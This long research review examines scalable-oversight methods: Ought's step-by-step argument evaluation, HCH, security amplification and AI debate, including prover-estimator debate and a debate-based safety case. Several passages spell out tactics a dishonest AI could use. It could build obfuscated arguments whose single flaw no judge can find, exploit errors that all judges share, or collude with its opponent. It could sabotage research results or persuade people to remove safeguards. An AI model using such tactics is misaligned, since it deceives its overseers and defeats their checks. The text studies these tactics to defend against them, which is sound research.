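Ought tested whether people could work in small pieces before anyone relied on AI systems to do so. In one experiment, people worked on mathematical programming puzzles in a relay. Each person spent a few minutes on a puzzle, wrote notes in a shared document and passed it on. A participant told John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, that people spent most of their turn catching up and kept repeating one another's work. Eventually, the participant said, someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn, and it was usually the same person. This account is second-hand, although Wentworth says it basically matches the official write-up. Shah had predicted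 that the relay would go badly with ten-minute turns on a hard puzzle, but he says he would have been much more optimistic about half-hour turns.

In the experiment closest to the council's problem, people judged arguments instead of solving puzzles. Ought (2020) described it in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false (with at least 90% confidence). One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations supporting each one. Another person who had read the review picked quotations to rebut each step.

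Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the full review, which could run to 5,000 characters. Some saw a subclaim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations from the review and 200 characters of rebuttal. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people gave a probability for each step, and Ought combined their numbers into one. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

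Ought compared full arguments, which had about four steps on average, with two simpler versions. About half of the roughly fifty claims were true.

| What the judges had between them | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

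People who saw only the claim did no better than chance, getting 20 of 51 right when they had to choose between true and false. The arguments therefore gave the judges some information, and the method rarely accepted a false claim. But it rejected more than half of the true ones, and rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time.

The figures also make the method look better than it was. Ought chose how to combine the judges' probabilities after seeing the data, separately for each row. For full arguments, it took nearly the lowest probability that any judge gave a step and let the step pass if that was above 23%. When it applied another rule to the same judgements, it accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges disagreed widely about individual steps and tended to believe even false claims.

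Ought concluded that judging step by step can separate some good arguments from bad ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The results did not show that subclaims did better than quotations alone. This is a serious gap, because the plan relies on deeper trees doing better than shallow ones. Ought also listed several flaws in the experiment, including that the same employees wrote the claims and the arguments, and knew what the experiment was for.

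The individual mistakes are more relevant to philosophy than the percentages are. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited it was spreading. Judges accepted that these supported the claim, but the subclaims didn't give the reason for the reviewer's excitement, which was that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. The person writing the rebuttal could not point out this omission because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that Ought studied.

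Some true claims failed because the evidence for them was spread across sentences. One review in Ebert's publication describes a woman who puts up with one rude or hostile person after another until she snaps. The whole paragraph shows that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence does. Ought hoped that larger trees could capture this kind of evidence.

Ought could count all these mistakes because someone had read the whole review, but no one can settle whether a philosophical argument is right just by reading all of it.

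*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) presented the results as evidence on whether amplification and similar methods could work. Ought planned follow-up experiments with longer texts and deeper trees. Some years later, Wei Dai commented on the announcement that he thought the results were inconclusive and could find nothing newer, and asked whether this had been the final update. Christiano was still on Ought's board in December 2021, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). According to Wentworth, by 2022 Ought was trying to make splitting work with better interfaces and machine learning, while Christiano had mostly moved on to more foundational research.

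Language models can now do the splitting. In 2023 a participant in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, had ChatGPT break one of Christiano's philosophical essays into lists of 10 or 100 questions, and then into sub-questions. Many of the questions were useful to someone new to the topic, but none was especially surprising, and the participant had to remove a lot of them to have time to read the rest. When Ryu and colleagues rewrote arguments as explicit premises, they found that writers leave many premises unstated, so the splitter may also have to add a great deal. No judge will examine a premise that the splitter omits, so an AI that writes these premises decides what the judges get to examine.

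### How small errors add up over fifty steps

Ought's arguments had only a few steps, but the council's forty pages might have fifty. If one judge checks each step and is right 98% of the time, a sound argument has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of passing all fifty, so the council would reject nearly two-thirds of such arguments.

Taking a majority vote of three judges on each step reduces the chance of error on that step from 2% to about 0.12%, because the majority is wrong only if at least two of the judges are (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³). The whole argument then passes about 94% of the time.

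This assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. If all three misjudge the same steps, voting leaves the figure at 36%. If half of each judge's errors are on steps that everyone gets wrong, the figure is about 60%, and adding more judges can't raise it above 61%. Iyengar's measurements on mathematics problems suggest that AI judges share many of their errors. The members of HCH might share even more, because they are all copies of the same person.

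Requiring every step to pass protects the council against bad arguments. If one of an argument's fifty steps is wrong and a single judge checks each step, the council will accept the argument only 0.7% of the time (0.02 × 0.98^49). An AI that wrote 30 such arguments, with unrelated flaws, would get at least one through about 20% of the time. But an AI that knew which mistakes all the judges miss could use one of those instead. Its argument would then pass as often as a sound one, and the majority vote would raise its chances to 94%, as it did for sound arguments.

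### Insights that need the whole argument

Wentworth calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He says that real bureaucracies work badly because coordination is hard, even though most people in them are decent and honestly trying to help. When a business owner and a lawyer write a contract together, for example, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who also knew the law to write a much better contract.

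An engineer commenting on his essay explains why. Ten people can design a better device than one person, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until they all understand much of the project. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and a team member who knew only about the laser would be unlikely to think of that. Philosophers often solve problems similarly, by giving up an assumption that seemed to belong to a different topic.

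Shah replies that copies of one agent would have less office politics than employees do, and that they could work out a good procedure once and use it everywhere. Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, adds that economists' usual explanations of inefficient organisations assume the members want different things. Wentworth answers that he has worked at startups of about twenty people who basically shared a goal and still had many coordination problems.

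Yudkowsky objects that the helpers may not understand what they are building together. His example is a group of helpers who each exist for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how they could invent an optimisation method that requires calculus. They might do it by following rules that add up to a clever program, but then none of them would understand the method. He compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese sentences by following instructions. Even if the man has good taste in restaurants, it wouldn't influence what the room orders, because he doesn't understand the sentences he produces. In the same way, a careful and honest helper can't correct a philosophical argument that only the group as a whole understands.

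Christiano agrees that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He plans to combine the helpers in ways that make the group more capable without creating a harmful search for results that none of them intended. He says the remaining disagreement is about how far people can divide up thinking, and he hopes to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

He also accepts that some abilities are lost when work is split among helpers. In *Universality and security amplification*, he discusses Wei Dai's example of a translator who has learned French from many examples and can't explain how they translate. If no helper sees a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may only be able to suggest a dictionary. Christiano would accept this loss if the group could still find and use outside expertise. Wei Dai replies in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that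 a person's sense of what it means to help someone and leave them in control may be like the translator's French. Philosophical judgement could be similar, since a philosopher may feel that an argument has gone wrong long before being able to say where.

Splitting can also fail when the judges have all the knowledge they need. Consider four statements about Anna:

1. If the machine destroys Anna's body and builds one copy, the copy is Anna.
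2. Whether a copy is Anna doesn't depend on whether another copy exists somewhere else.
3. If two people are each Anna, they are the same person.
4. Two people in different places are not the same person.

Many people would accept each of these statements on its own. But suppose the machine builds two copies. By statements 1 and 2, each copy is Anna, so by statement 3 they are the same person, which statement 4 denies. If four judges see one statement each, each judge may accept theirs, and the council will have accepted a contradiction.

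Someone who reads all four together can find the problem, so a good tree would include a question about whether they are consistent. Checking consistency gets much harder as arguments grow. Fifty premises form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a contradiction might involve more than three. A prover could help with the search, but only after someone had translated the premises into logic without changing their meaning. Researchers working on debate have found a related problem with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

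### A message that spreads through the tree

Members of HCH send each other written answers, which could mislead their readers. Wentworth imagines a helper far down the tree who ignores the assigned question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the reader above finds this compelling, they pass it on. People at each level choose which messages to send further up, so even though everyone is trying to help, the messages that reach the top are the persuasive ones that people most want to repeat, whether or not they are true.

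Such a message is more likely to appear in a larger tree. A tree with ten helpers per member and six levels below the top has about 1.1 million members, so a message that only one person in a million would write should turn up about once. Larger trees will produce many such messages, and the most contagious will spread furthest.

Ought's judges couldn't spread messages like this because they passed on only a probability. It is harder to impose that limit on a tree that has to work out its own arguments, since the people in it can't explain an idea with just a number. Wentworth thinks copies of himself would watch for contagious messages, but he isn't confident, and he suspects that most people wrongly think the same about copies of themselves. He would be much more optimistic if the tree could run experiments, but experiments would rarely help with philosophy.

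Christiano proposes limiting how much each member reads. He distinguishes accidents from attacks. An accident might be a helper who behaves destructively one day in a million, and a large group can outvote that helper. An attack is a message that reliably makes its reader stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Ten copies of the same person would all fall for it, so outvoting doesn't work. He calls the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members "security amplification."

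His idea is that a successful attack has to be fairly complex, so if the group breaks every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack, no member will ever read an attack. To measure complexity, he imagines a well-meaning person who picks questions at random in a variety of ways. If µ(*Q*) is the chance that this person picks question *Q*, its complexity is *k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*), so less likely questions are more complex. With logarithms to base 2, a one-in-a-billion question has a complexity of about 30.

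Sub-questions tend to be simpler by this measure because the same one comes up in many contexts. Someone might ask when an event happened because they want to know whether it caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Christiano calculates that when each question splits into *N* sub-questions, a sub-question is simpler than the original if nobody who sees it could guess the original with a probability above 1/(2*N*). With 16 sub-questions, the limit is 1 in 32, so each sub-question must leave out about five bits of information. This could be hard in philosophy. For example, a helper who is asked whether two people in different places can be one person has a good idea of what the discussion is about.

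He also estimates that ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds can produce about 2 million a year. He thinks that with some effort to look for dangerous questions, testers could easily check whether 100 million random ones include an attack, and he would be surprised if any of them worked on a careful reader. He would feel quite unsafe relying on 10^30 questions being harmless, and doesn't know at what number in between attacks would start to appear. He is sure his definition of complexity is not the right one, but expects that researchers can find a better one.

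Even if every member reads only safe questions, the group can still go wrong. Contagious ideas might spread through the whole group. Christiano thinks applying the same method to groups of groups could probably deal with this, but he calls the matter complicated and confusing. A series of innocent steps could also lead to a harmful result. For example, one member might describe what the user values, and another might work out which action best serves that description, without anyone asking whether the description is good enough to act on.

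If the method works, a fairly small set of simple questions would be enough to build up arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. Christiano expects those questions to look more like a solution to metaphilosophy, which would automate how people answer philosophical problems, than like the answer to a particular problem, such as which decision theory (account of rational choice) is correct. In *Indirect decision theory*, he says he is not yet convinced that people can't delegate decision theory to an AI. If amplification works well, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will understand this core of simple questions, and that otherwise it will be something messy that the AI has learned from humans.

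His measure of complexity is designed to catch unusual messages, but a philosophical mistake can be simple and common. If nearly everyone gives the wrong answer to a short question about whether Anna could survive being copied, that question counts as simple, and members will still read it no matter how finely the group divides its work. Every copy of Hugh will give the same wrong answer, and the copies above will build on it.

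## The theory of debate between two AIs before a weaker judge

HCH needs good answers at every point of an enormous tree. Debate, a related proposal, has two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge and rewards each for winning. Each AI looks for the weakest point in the other's argument, so the judge follows only one path down the tree. One AI might tell the council that the programs have rights, while the other attacks the forty pages where they seem weakest.

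The idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, who found it while trying to understand Christiano's amplification better.

### How the game works

1. Both AIs see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which AI said the most true and useful things.
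5. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to help its opponent.

The two AIs are usually copies of one model, which plays many of these debates and learns from the judge's verdicts. After training, it can stop at step 2 and just give its answer. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, stressed on the AXRP podcast that a single transcript proves little. The judge has seen only one line of argument and has to assume that the losing side would have raised a better objection if there had been one.

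Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists all the advantages of each place. If the first AI now switches to Hawaii, it loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This rule keeps debates short, but it also penalises changing position, which philosophers often do when they meet a good objection.

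The theory depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim is true, the best way to win is to choose the true answer and defend it well. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis that people must test in each setting. They also admit that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both AIs for honesty instead, but two AIs with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies.

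Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about human discussion in a 2016 essay. He argued that a serious exchange needs a thesis, a critique, a response and a counter-response, because both critics and the people who respond to them can be careless when they expect no reply. Wei Dai has wondered whether this essay influenced the debate proposal, which doesn't cite it.

### What a limited judge can decide in theory

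Irving and colleagues support their claim with a result from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to answer a question grows with the question's length. They replace the human judge with a program limited to polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is two, a question twice as long takes four times the work. With exponential growth, each extra symbol might double the work, and a question a few hundred symbols long would take too long to answer.

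PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse memory, the set includes questions that seem to need exponential time, such as whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of turns is limited. The theorem is that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if both AIs debate as well as possible.

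The proof builds up from shorter games. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to work out. If an AI may offer an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as whether a sudoku has a solution. If a second AI may object, the judge can settle whether some first move *x* survives every reply *y*. Each further round adds another "for some" or "for every":

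∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

Here *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict on the finished exchange. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas like this can express every problem in PSPACE.

Counting prime numbers shows why so little checking is enough. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total, and says 16 are below 50 and 10 are from 50 upwards. Bob disputes the 16. She splits that into 9 below 25 and 7 from 25 to 49, and Bob disputes the 7. After a few more rounds Alice has to claim that 49 is prime, and the judge works out that it is 7 × 7. The judge has checked only some additions and one number. Nobody could count all the primes of up to a hundred digits one by one, but about 330 halvings would be enough to settle a dispute about their total.

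But Bob had to know which half contained the false count. He can know this in the theorem because it assumes both AIs have unlimited computing power, which is one reason Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. The theorem also assumes that the judge is always right about the last step. Anyone can check 7 × 7, but the last step of a philosophical debate may be much harder to check.

### A debate about deleting a program

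Suppose the council asks whether the company would wrong one of its programs by deleting it for no good reason. Alice says it would, because the program wants to go on existing, and frustrating someone's strong desire for no good reason wrongs them. Bob could attack either premise. He attacks the first, saying that the program only prints sentences about wanting things.

Alice replies that the program also acts on them: when it can, it gives up computing time to keep a backup of itself. Bob accepts this because the company's logs confirm it. But he says that a thermostat also acts to keep a room warm, and unplugging one wrongs nobody. Alice answers that the program weighs this aim against others and changes its plans, which a thermostat can't do. Bob agrees that they differ in this way but says it doesn't matter, because frustrating a want wrongs someone only if they can feel something. Alice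 replies that a person who had lost all feeling would still be wronged by someone who killed them against their will.

Over forty pages, the dispute has narrowed to whether it is possible to wrong someone who feels nothing by frustrating their desires. This is real progress, because the council can see what it has to decide and no longer needs to worry about the logs or the thermostat. But it has no calculation that would settle the question, and philosophers who understand the question well disagree about the answer.

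If the councillors' intuition about a question is wrong, more training can make things worse. Alice and Bob choose which path the debate takes, so training also selects for the paths that persuade judges. An AI defending a false answer will learn to steer the debate towards questions that judges get wrong, where its opponent can't win by being right.

Irving and colleagues also worry that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a good argument may rest on a premise that both AIs accept but the judge doesn't. They suggest using several judges, selecting or teaching better ones, or finding out which questions people can't judge. They add that someone could reasonably believe debate works for telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

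One of their checks, which doesn't require knowing the right answer, is to ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the last few statements still swing that opinion back and forth, as the books for and against Velikovsky did to Scott Alexander's, the debate hasn't settled anything. A stable opinion doesn't show as clearly that the debate succeeded, because the judge may have settled on a prejudice.

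An AI may also argue that the question is too hard to answer, and Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this when the AI can justify it. In the debate about deletion, "too hard to answer" might be the best answer. But if pleading ignorance always wins, the council learns nothing. Irving and colleagues note that people could measure how often AIs plead ignorance, but might not notice when an AI should have pleaded ignorance and didn't.

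Some disputes never narrow to a small step that both sides describe in the same way. A commenter on a later post about debate gives the example of an atheist who tells a Christian that God can't explain the complexity of life, because God would be even more complex. The Christian replies that God is perfectly simple, and that simple things are more powerful than complex ones. This reply draws on an old and fairly consistent theory of simplicity, and the Christian can answer each new objection with another part of it. Wei Dai goes further and suggests that philosophy may be an endless debate.

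### Holding a debater to one meaning

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe testing the game with people in place of AIs. People who knew a lot of physics debated physics problems before judges who knew little. Dishonest debaters soon found ways around the rules, such as changing the subject or making a series of true statements that together suggested something false. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters break each answer into separate claims, and let them contest whether the claims supported the answer.

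Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one problem about melting icebergs, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and an air bubble inside it in one part of the argument, but only the ice in another. Each part looked fine to a judge who saw only that part.

Their solution, cross-examination, relies on being able to copy an AI. When a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater. Later, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers at random, the opponent can ask several times and show the judge the contradictory answers. The experiments used human debaters, who can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

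This would work well on the council's argument that whatever can suffer has rights. The opponent would ask a saved copy of the author which meaning of "suffer" it meant, and either answer would reveal a weakness in one of the premises. It would not help with the final question about deletion, because Alice and Bob already agree on what that question means.

Barnes and Christiano also deduct a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chooses where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows where the error is can reach it in a few choices and win back the lost points, while a liar attacking a correct argument keeps losing points without finding an error.

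In theory, cross-examination extends the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long, but that a computer can check in time proportional to some fixed power of the proof's length. The result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

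Because real debaters have limits, debate faces what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest AI might give the council an argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and one of which is false. Both AIs know that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because they have a separate argument against it, but neither knows which step is false. The honest AI can only pick a step at random, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the flaw.

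The honest AI could truthfully tell the council that the argument must have a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest AI could make the same complaint about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. In both cases the council sees a long argument, a defender who says that every step is very probably right, and a critic who says that one of them is wrong. Any step the council examines will be correct if the argument is sound, and almost certainly correct even if the argument is flawed.

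The council therefore has no good rule for deciding who wins. If it accepts an argument whenever the critic fails to find a flaw, the dishonest argument wins 999 times in 1,000. If it sides with the critic instead, no long argument can win. Checking more steps raises the council's confidence slowly. If it starts at even odds and finds 100 random steps correct, it should be only about 53% confident that the argument is sound, and it would have to check 889 steps to reach 90%.

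Such an argument is easier to make than it sounds. Suppose a liar wants to defend a false claim *F*. They choose a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then claim both that *A* is true and that if *A* is true, then *F* is true. In logic, "if *A* then *F*" is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and the liar has no idea which.

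Next, the liar defends *A* with another uncertain statement, *B*, by making two claims: "if *B* then *A*", and "if that conditional is true, then *A* is true". If *A* is true, both claims are true. If *A* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*. The liar treats the other half of the argument in the same way. Every round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so ten rounds give 1,024 claims and thirty give about a billion, which is too many for even a patient council to check.

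The liar looks for subclaims that an honest person might use, and that are probably true if the answer is right but about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for every physics question they were studying. Barnes later said on AXRP that they had mostly looked over the arguments and had not shown by rigorous experiment that the tactic works.

The honest AI can sometimes persuade the council that an argument is suspicious as a whole. For example, a liar might claim that a certain enormous number has no prime factors, and split this into "none below *X*" and "none above *X*". Nobody can tell which half is false without finding the factors. But the honest AI can point out that finding them is known to be extremely hard, so the critic's failure to identify the false half is weak evidence for the claim. It can also point out that an error in its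 own short proof that the number has factors would be much easier to find. This approach didn't work with the physics problems because honest arguments looked too much like dishonest ones. Two of the arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument filled in, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

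An expert who has worked through hundreds of similar problems may sense that an approach is going wrong. Barnes points out that such knowledge doesn't consist of steps, so a debater can't easily defend it before a judge who lacks the experience.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust two kinds of long argument. The first kind has few enough steps, relative to the effort spent on training, that random checks can find a single error. The second kind is robust, meaning its conclusion could be false only if many of its steps were wrong. If a false conclusion would require 100 bad steps in 1,000, checking 22 steps at random would find at least one bad step about 90% of the time. Philosophers sometimes argue this way, by collecting many independent considerations that support the same conclusion. But an argument from premises to a conclusion usually fails if even one premise is false.

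### Writing the whole argument out

One repair is to stop the debaters from leaving parts of the argument unexpanded. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed games in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the liar uses exponentially many. The debate is called doubly efficient because neither the honest AI nor the judge has to do too much work. It also works for AI systems that behave partly at random. The original game could not handle these well, because a liar could choose "random" events that each looked plausible but together made a very unlikely outcome.

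The drawback is that the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. The honest opponent can then go through it line by line and show the judge the first error. A liar can't hide an error behind a claim that would take further debate to unpack.

For some questions, the complete argument that a person could check is far too long for even an AI to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes this version of an argument from the version an AI can check. If, for example, the AI's version had 10,000 steps and the human version grew as the cube of that number, the human version would have a trillion steps.

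Forty pages on digital minds present the opposite problem. The argument is already written out, and its authors could probably state every premise, but they can't write out a complete justification for the premise that people who feel nothing can be wronged. Each reason they give will need another, until they reach something that the council just finds plausible. Doubly-efficient debate removes hidden steps, but the council may still be wrong about a step it can see.

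### Letting the critic give probabilities

Another repair still lets the debaters unpack only part of an argument, but changes their roles. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then choose one subclaim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim.

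As before, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a simplified version of the scoring, suppose Bob gives a step a 99% chance of being true, and Alice says that this is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.01 points, and if it is false, she loses 0.99. Over many debates, she gains points overall only if more than 99% of the steps she challenges this way are true. The scoring also discourages Bob from doubting everything, because if he gives obviously true steps a 50% chance, Alice gains half a point each time she challenges one.

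In the dishonest argument with one false step in 1,000, Bob gives every step a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice can't identify a wrong figure because she doesn't know where the flaw is. But at those probabilities, 1,000 steps could easily include a false one, which would be enough to leave the conclusion unsupported. Alice therefore fails to establish her claim, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

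Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. First, an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does. They construct this Bob by fixing how Alice plays and then having her play repeatedly against herself. Second, an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly.

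A sound argument of 1,000 steps can easily fail this condition. Suppose Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9% when it should be 100%. Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any one step's probability, but together the small errors may undermine her conclusion and make her lose even though she is right. She would do better with an argument that needs only 600 of 1,000 independent pieces of evidence to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the loss of delicate arguments because the judge can't tell the true ones from the false ones. They think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements.

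This is good advice for some philosophical arguments. Suppose an AI argues that the company should spend its entire budget on its programs' welfare, because there are a billion of them and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to suffer terribly. If the chance is zero, the conclusion no longer follows, and nobody can tell one in a million from zero by reflecting on the nature of mind. The game would therefore reject the argument, whether or not its conclusion is true. An argument with three premises is usually stable, even if its premises are false, because lowering each premise's probability by a tenth of a point lowers the conclusion's by at most about three tenths.

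The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others instead of the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake.

The mathematics also treats human judgement as an oracle, a source that a program can consult and that is always correct. The theorems show only that the winning answer will match what a certain procedure would conclude from people's judgements. If people are wrong about whether someone without feelings can be wronged, the procedure is wrong too, and the theorem still holds. The main results apply only to questions whose true answer, yes or no, has a proof that the procedure can check. They don't cover philosophical claims that people can neither prove nor refute from judgements they trust.

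### A safety case based on debate

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to work out what else would have to be true before anyone could rely on debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Theirs makes four claims:

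1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives mostly honest answers.
3. The agent will stay honest while the company uses it, because training continues during use.
4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

The first claim needs evidence that training has explored enough strategies. Two AIs might quietly agree not to point out each other's flaws. One author explains in the online discussion that a debater who does this gives up reward, since it would win by pointing out the other's flaws. If the company could verify that no untried strategy would earn much more reward, it would have evidence against such an agreement. The authors have ideas for obtaining this guarantee but don't know whether any will work. A commenter argues that a full guarantee would be almost as hard as the original problem, because it would require being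 able to make an AI reveal anything it knows that people could verify.

For the second claim, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate and "good human input". If an argument is unstable, the agent gives no answer, which is safe but could happen too often for the agent to be useful. The sketch also notes that debate might miss a research paper whose statements are all true but whose framing misleads. This limitation is serious in philosophy, where choosing the framing is a large part of the work.

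One author calls the fourth claim the weakest part of the sketch. The company has to keep its safeguards running, and the agent might persuade someone to remove them. The sketch also applies only where no single error is disastrous, which excludes a council that grants or denies rights to thousands of programs based on one answer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general because researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after building it, while engineers in other safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

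### Wei Dai's objection and Irving's reply

Wei Dai questioned the assumption of good human input in the discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Judges could face kinds of questions they have never considered, both in training and in use. A judge might then give a confused answer, need a long time to think philosophically, or fall for an unfamiliar kind of manipulation. He says people generally cope with new kinds of questions by doing philosophy, but this is very slow, and an AI trained to imitate human judges may not learn to do it.

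Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the sketch and the originator of debate, broadly agreed. His group planned to assume that people are usually right about ordinary questions, and to look for versions of debate that report uncertainty when a debate leads too far from such questions. He conceded that this approach won't be competitive if the questions people most need answered are all far from ordinary ones. He also suggested formalising parts of a subject so that less depends on human judgement.

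Wei Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident that a formal theory in philosophy is right, citing decision theory, where proposals that looked good at first turned out to have flaws. He added that people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them, as the split between analytic and continental philosophy seems to show. He hopes that people can still make progress if left alone, but doubts that the process could withstand strong outside pressure.

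Irving answered with an analogy from physics. Newton's theory is wrong, but it works across a large range of speeds and sizes, and even before relativity, physicists knew the range over which they had tested it. Suppose the AIs know a better theory of some philosophical topic but can't get people to accept it. They might still convince a judge that a question lies outside the range where the old theory is reliable. The judge would then decline to answer that question but could keep using the old theory elsewhere. Irving accepts that this limits what people can get from their AIs. The approach would fail badly if those people were competing with someone who could use the better theory.

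Wei Dai had already asked what would happen if an AI answered every physics question with Newton's theory, and expected disaster, especially with adversaries around. Irving's answer depends on recognising the questions that Newton's theory can't handle. Physicists can recognise them by measuring speed and size. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how far a question about digital minds is from the cases where human moral intuitions are reliable, so the two AIs would have to debate that too, before the same judge.

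Another participant in the discussion thought that Wei Dai's worry was largely separate from getting debate to work. Questions whose true answers are hard to find arise in technical subjects as much as in philosophy. In ethics and decision theory, this commenter believes, there is no true answer, and people have to weigh their intuitions against each other and decide what they want. On that view, the council can't be wrong about the programs in the way it could be wrong about a prime number. It could still deliberate badly, and the commenter agrees that choosing the wrong way to deliberate might waste most of the value of the future. Debate would then need some other standard for a good verdict, which none of the theorems provides.

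## Debate experiments with human and model judges

Researchers test whether debate works in practice by having judges decide questions with known answers and counting how many they get right. In the most common design, two debaters read a long passage, then one defends the correct answer to a question about it and the other defends a wrong answer. The judge sees only the debate, including any quotations from the passage. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual version, which takes its questions from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions.

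Researchers compare judges' scores in debate with their scores without help and under consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy is close to the council's situation, where one AI makes a forty-page argument with no opponent.

### Hidden passages

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a passage write the best case for a right answer and for a wrong one. Reading both cases did not help people who hadn't read the full passage. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

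In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hired human debaters, some from a university debate team, and found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent would have had every reason to quote that evidence. Better debaters also seemed to make judges more accurate, while better consultants seemed to make them less accurate.

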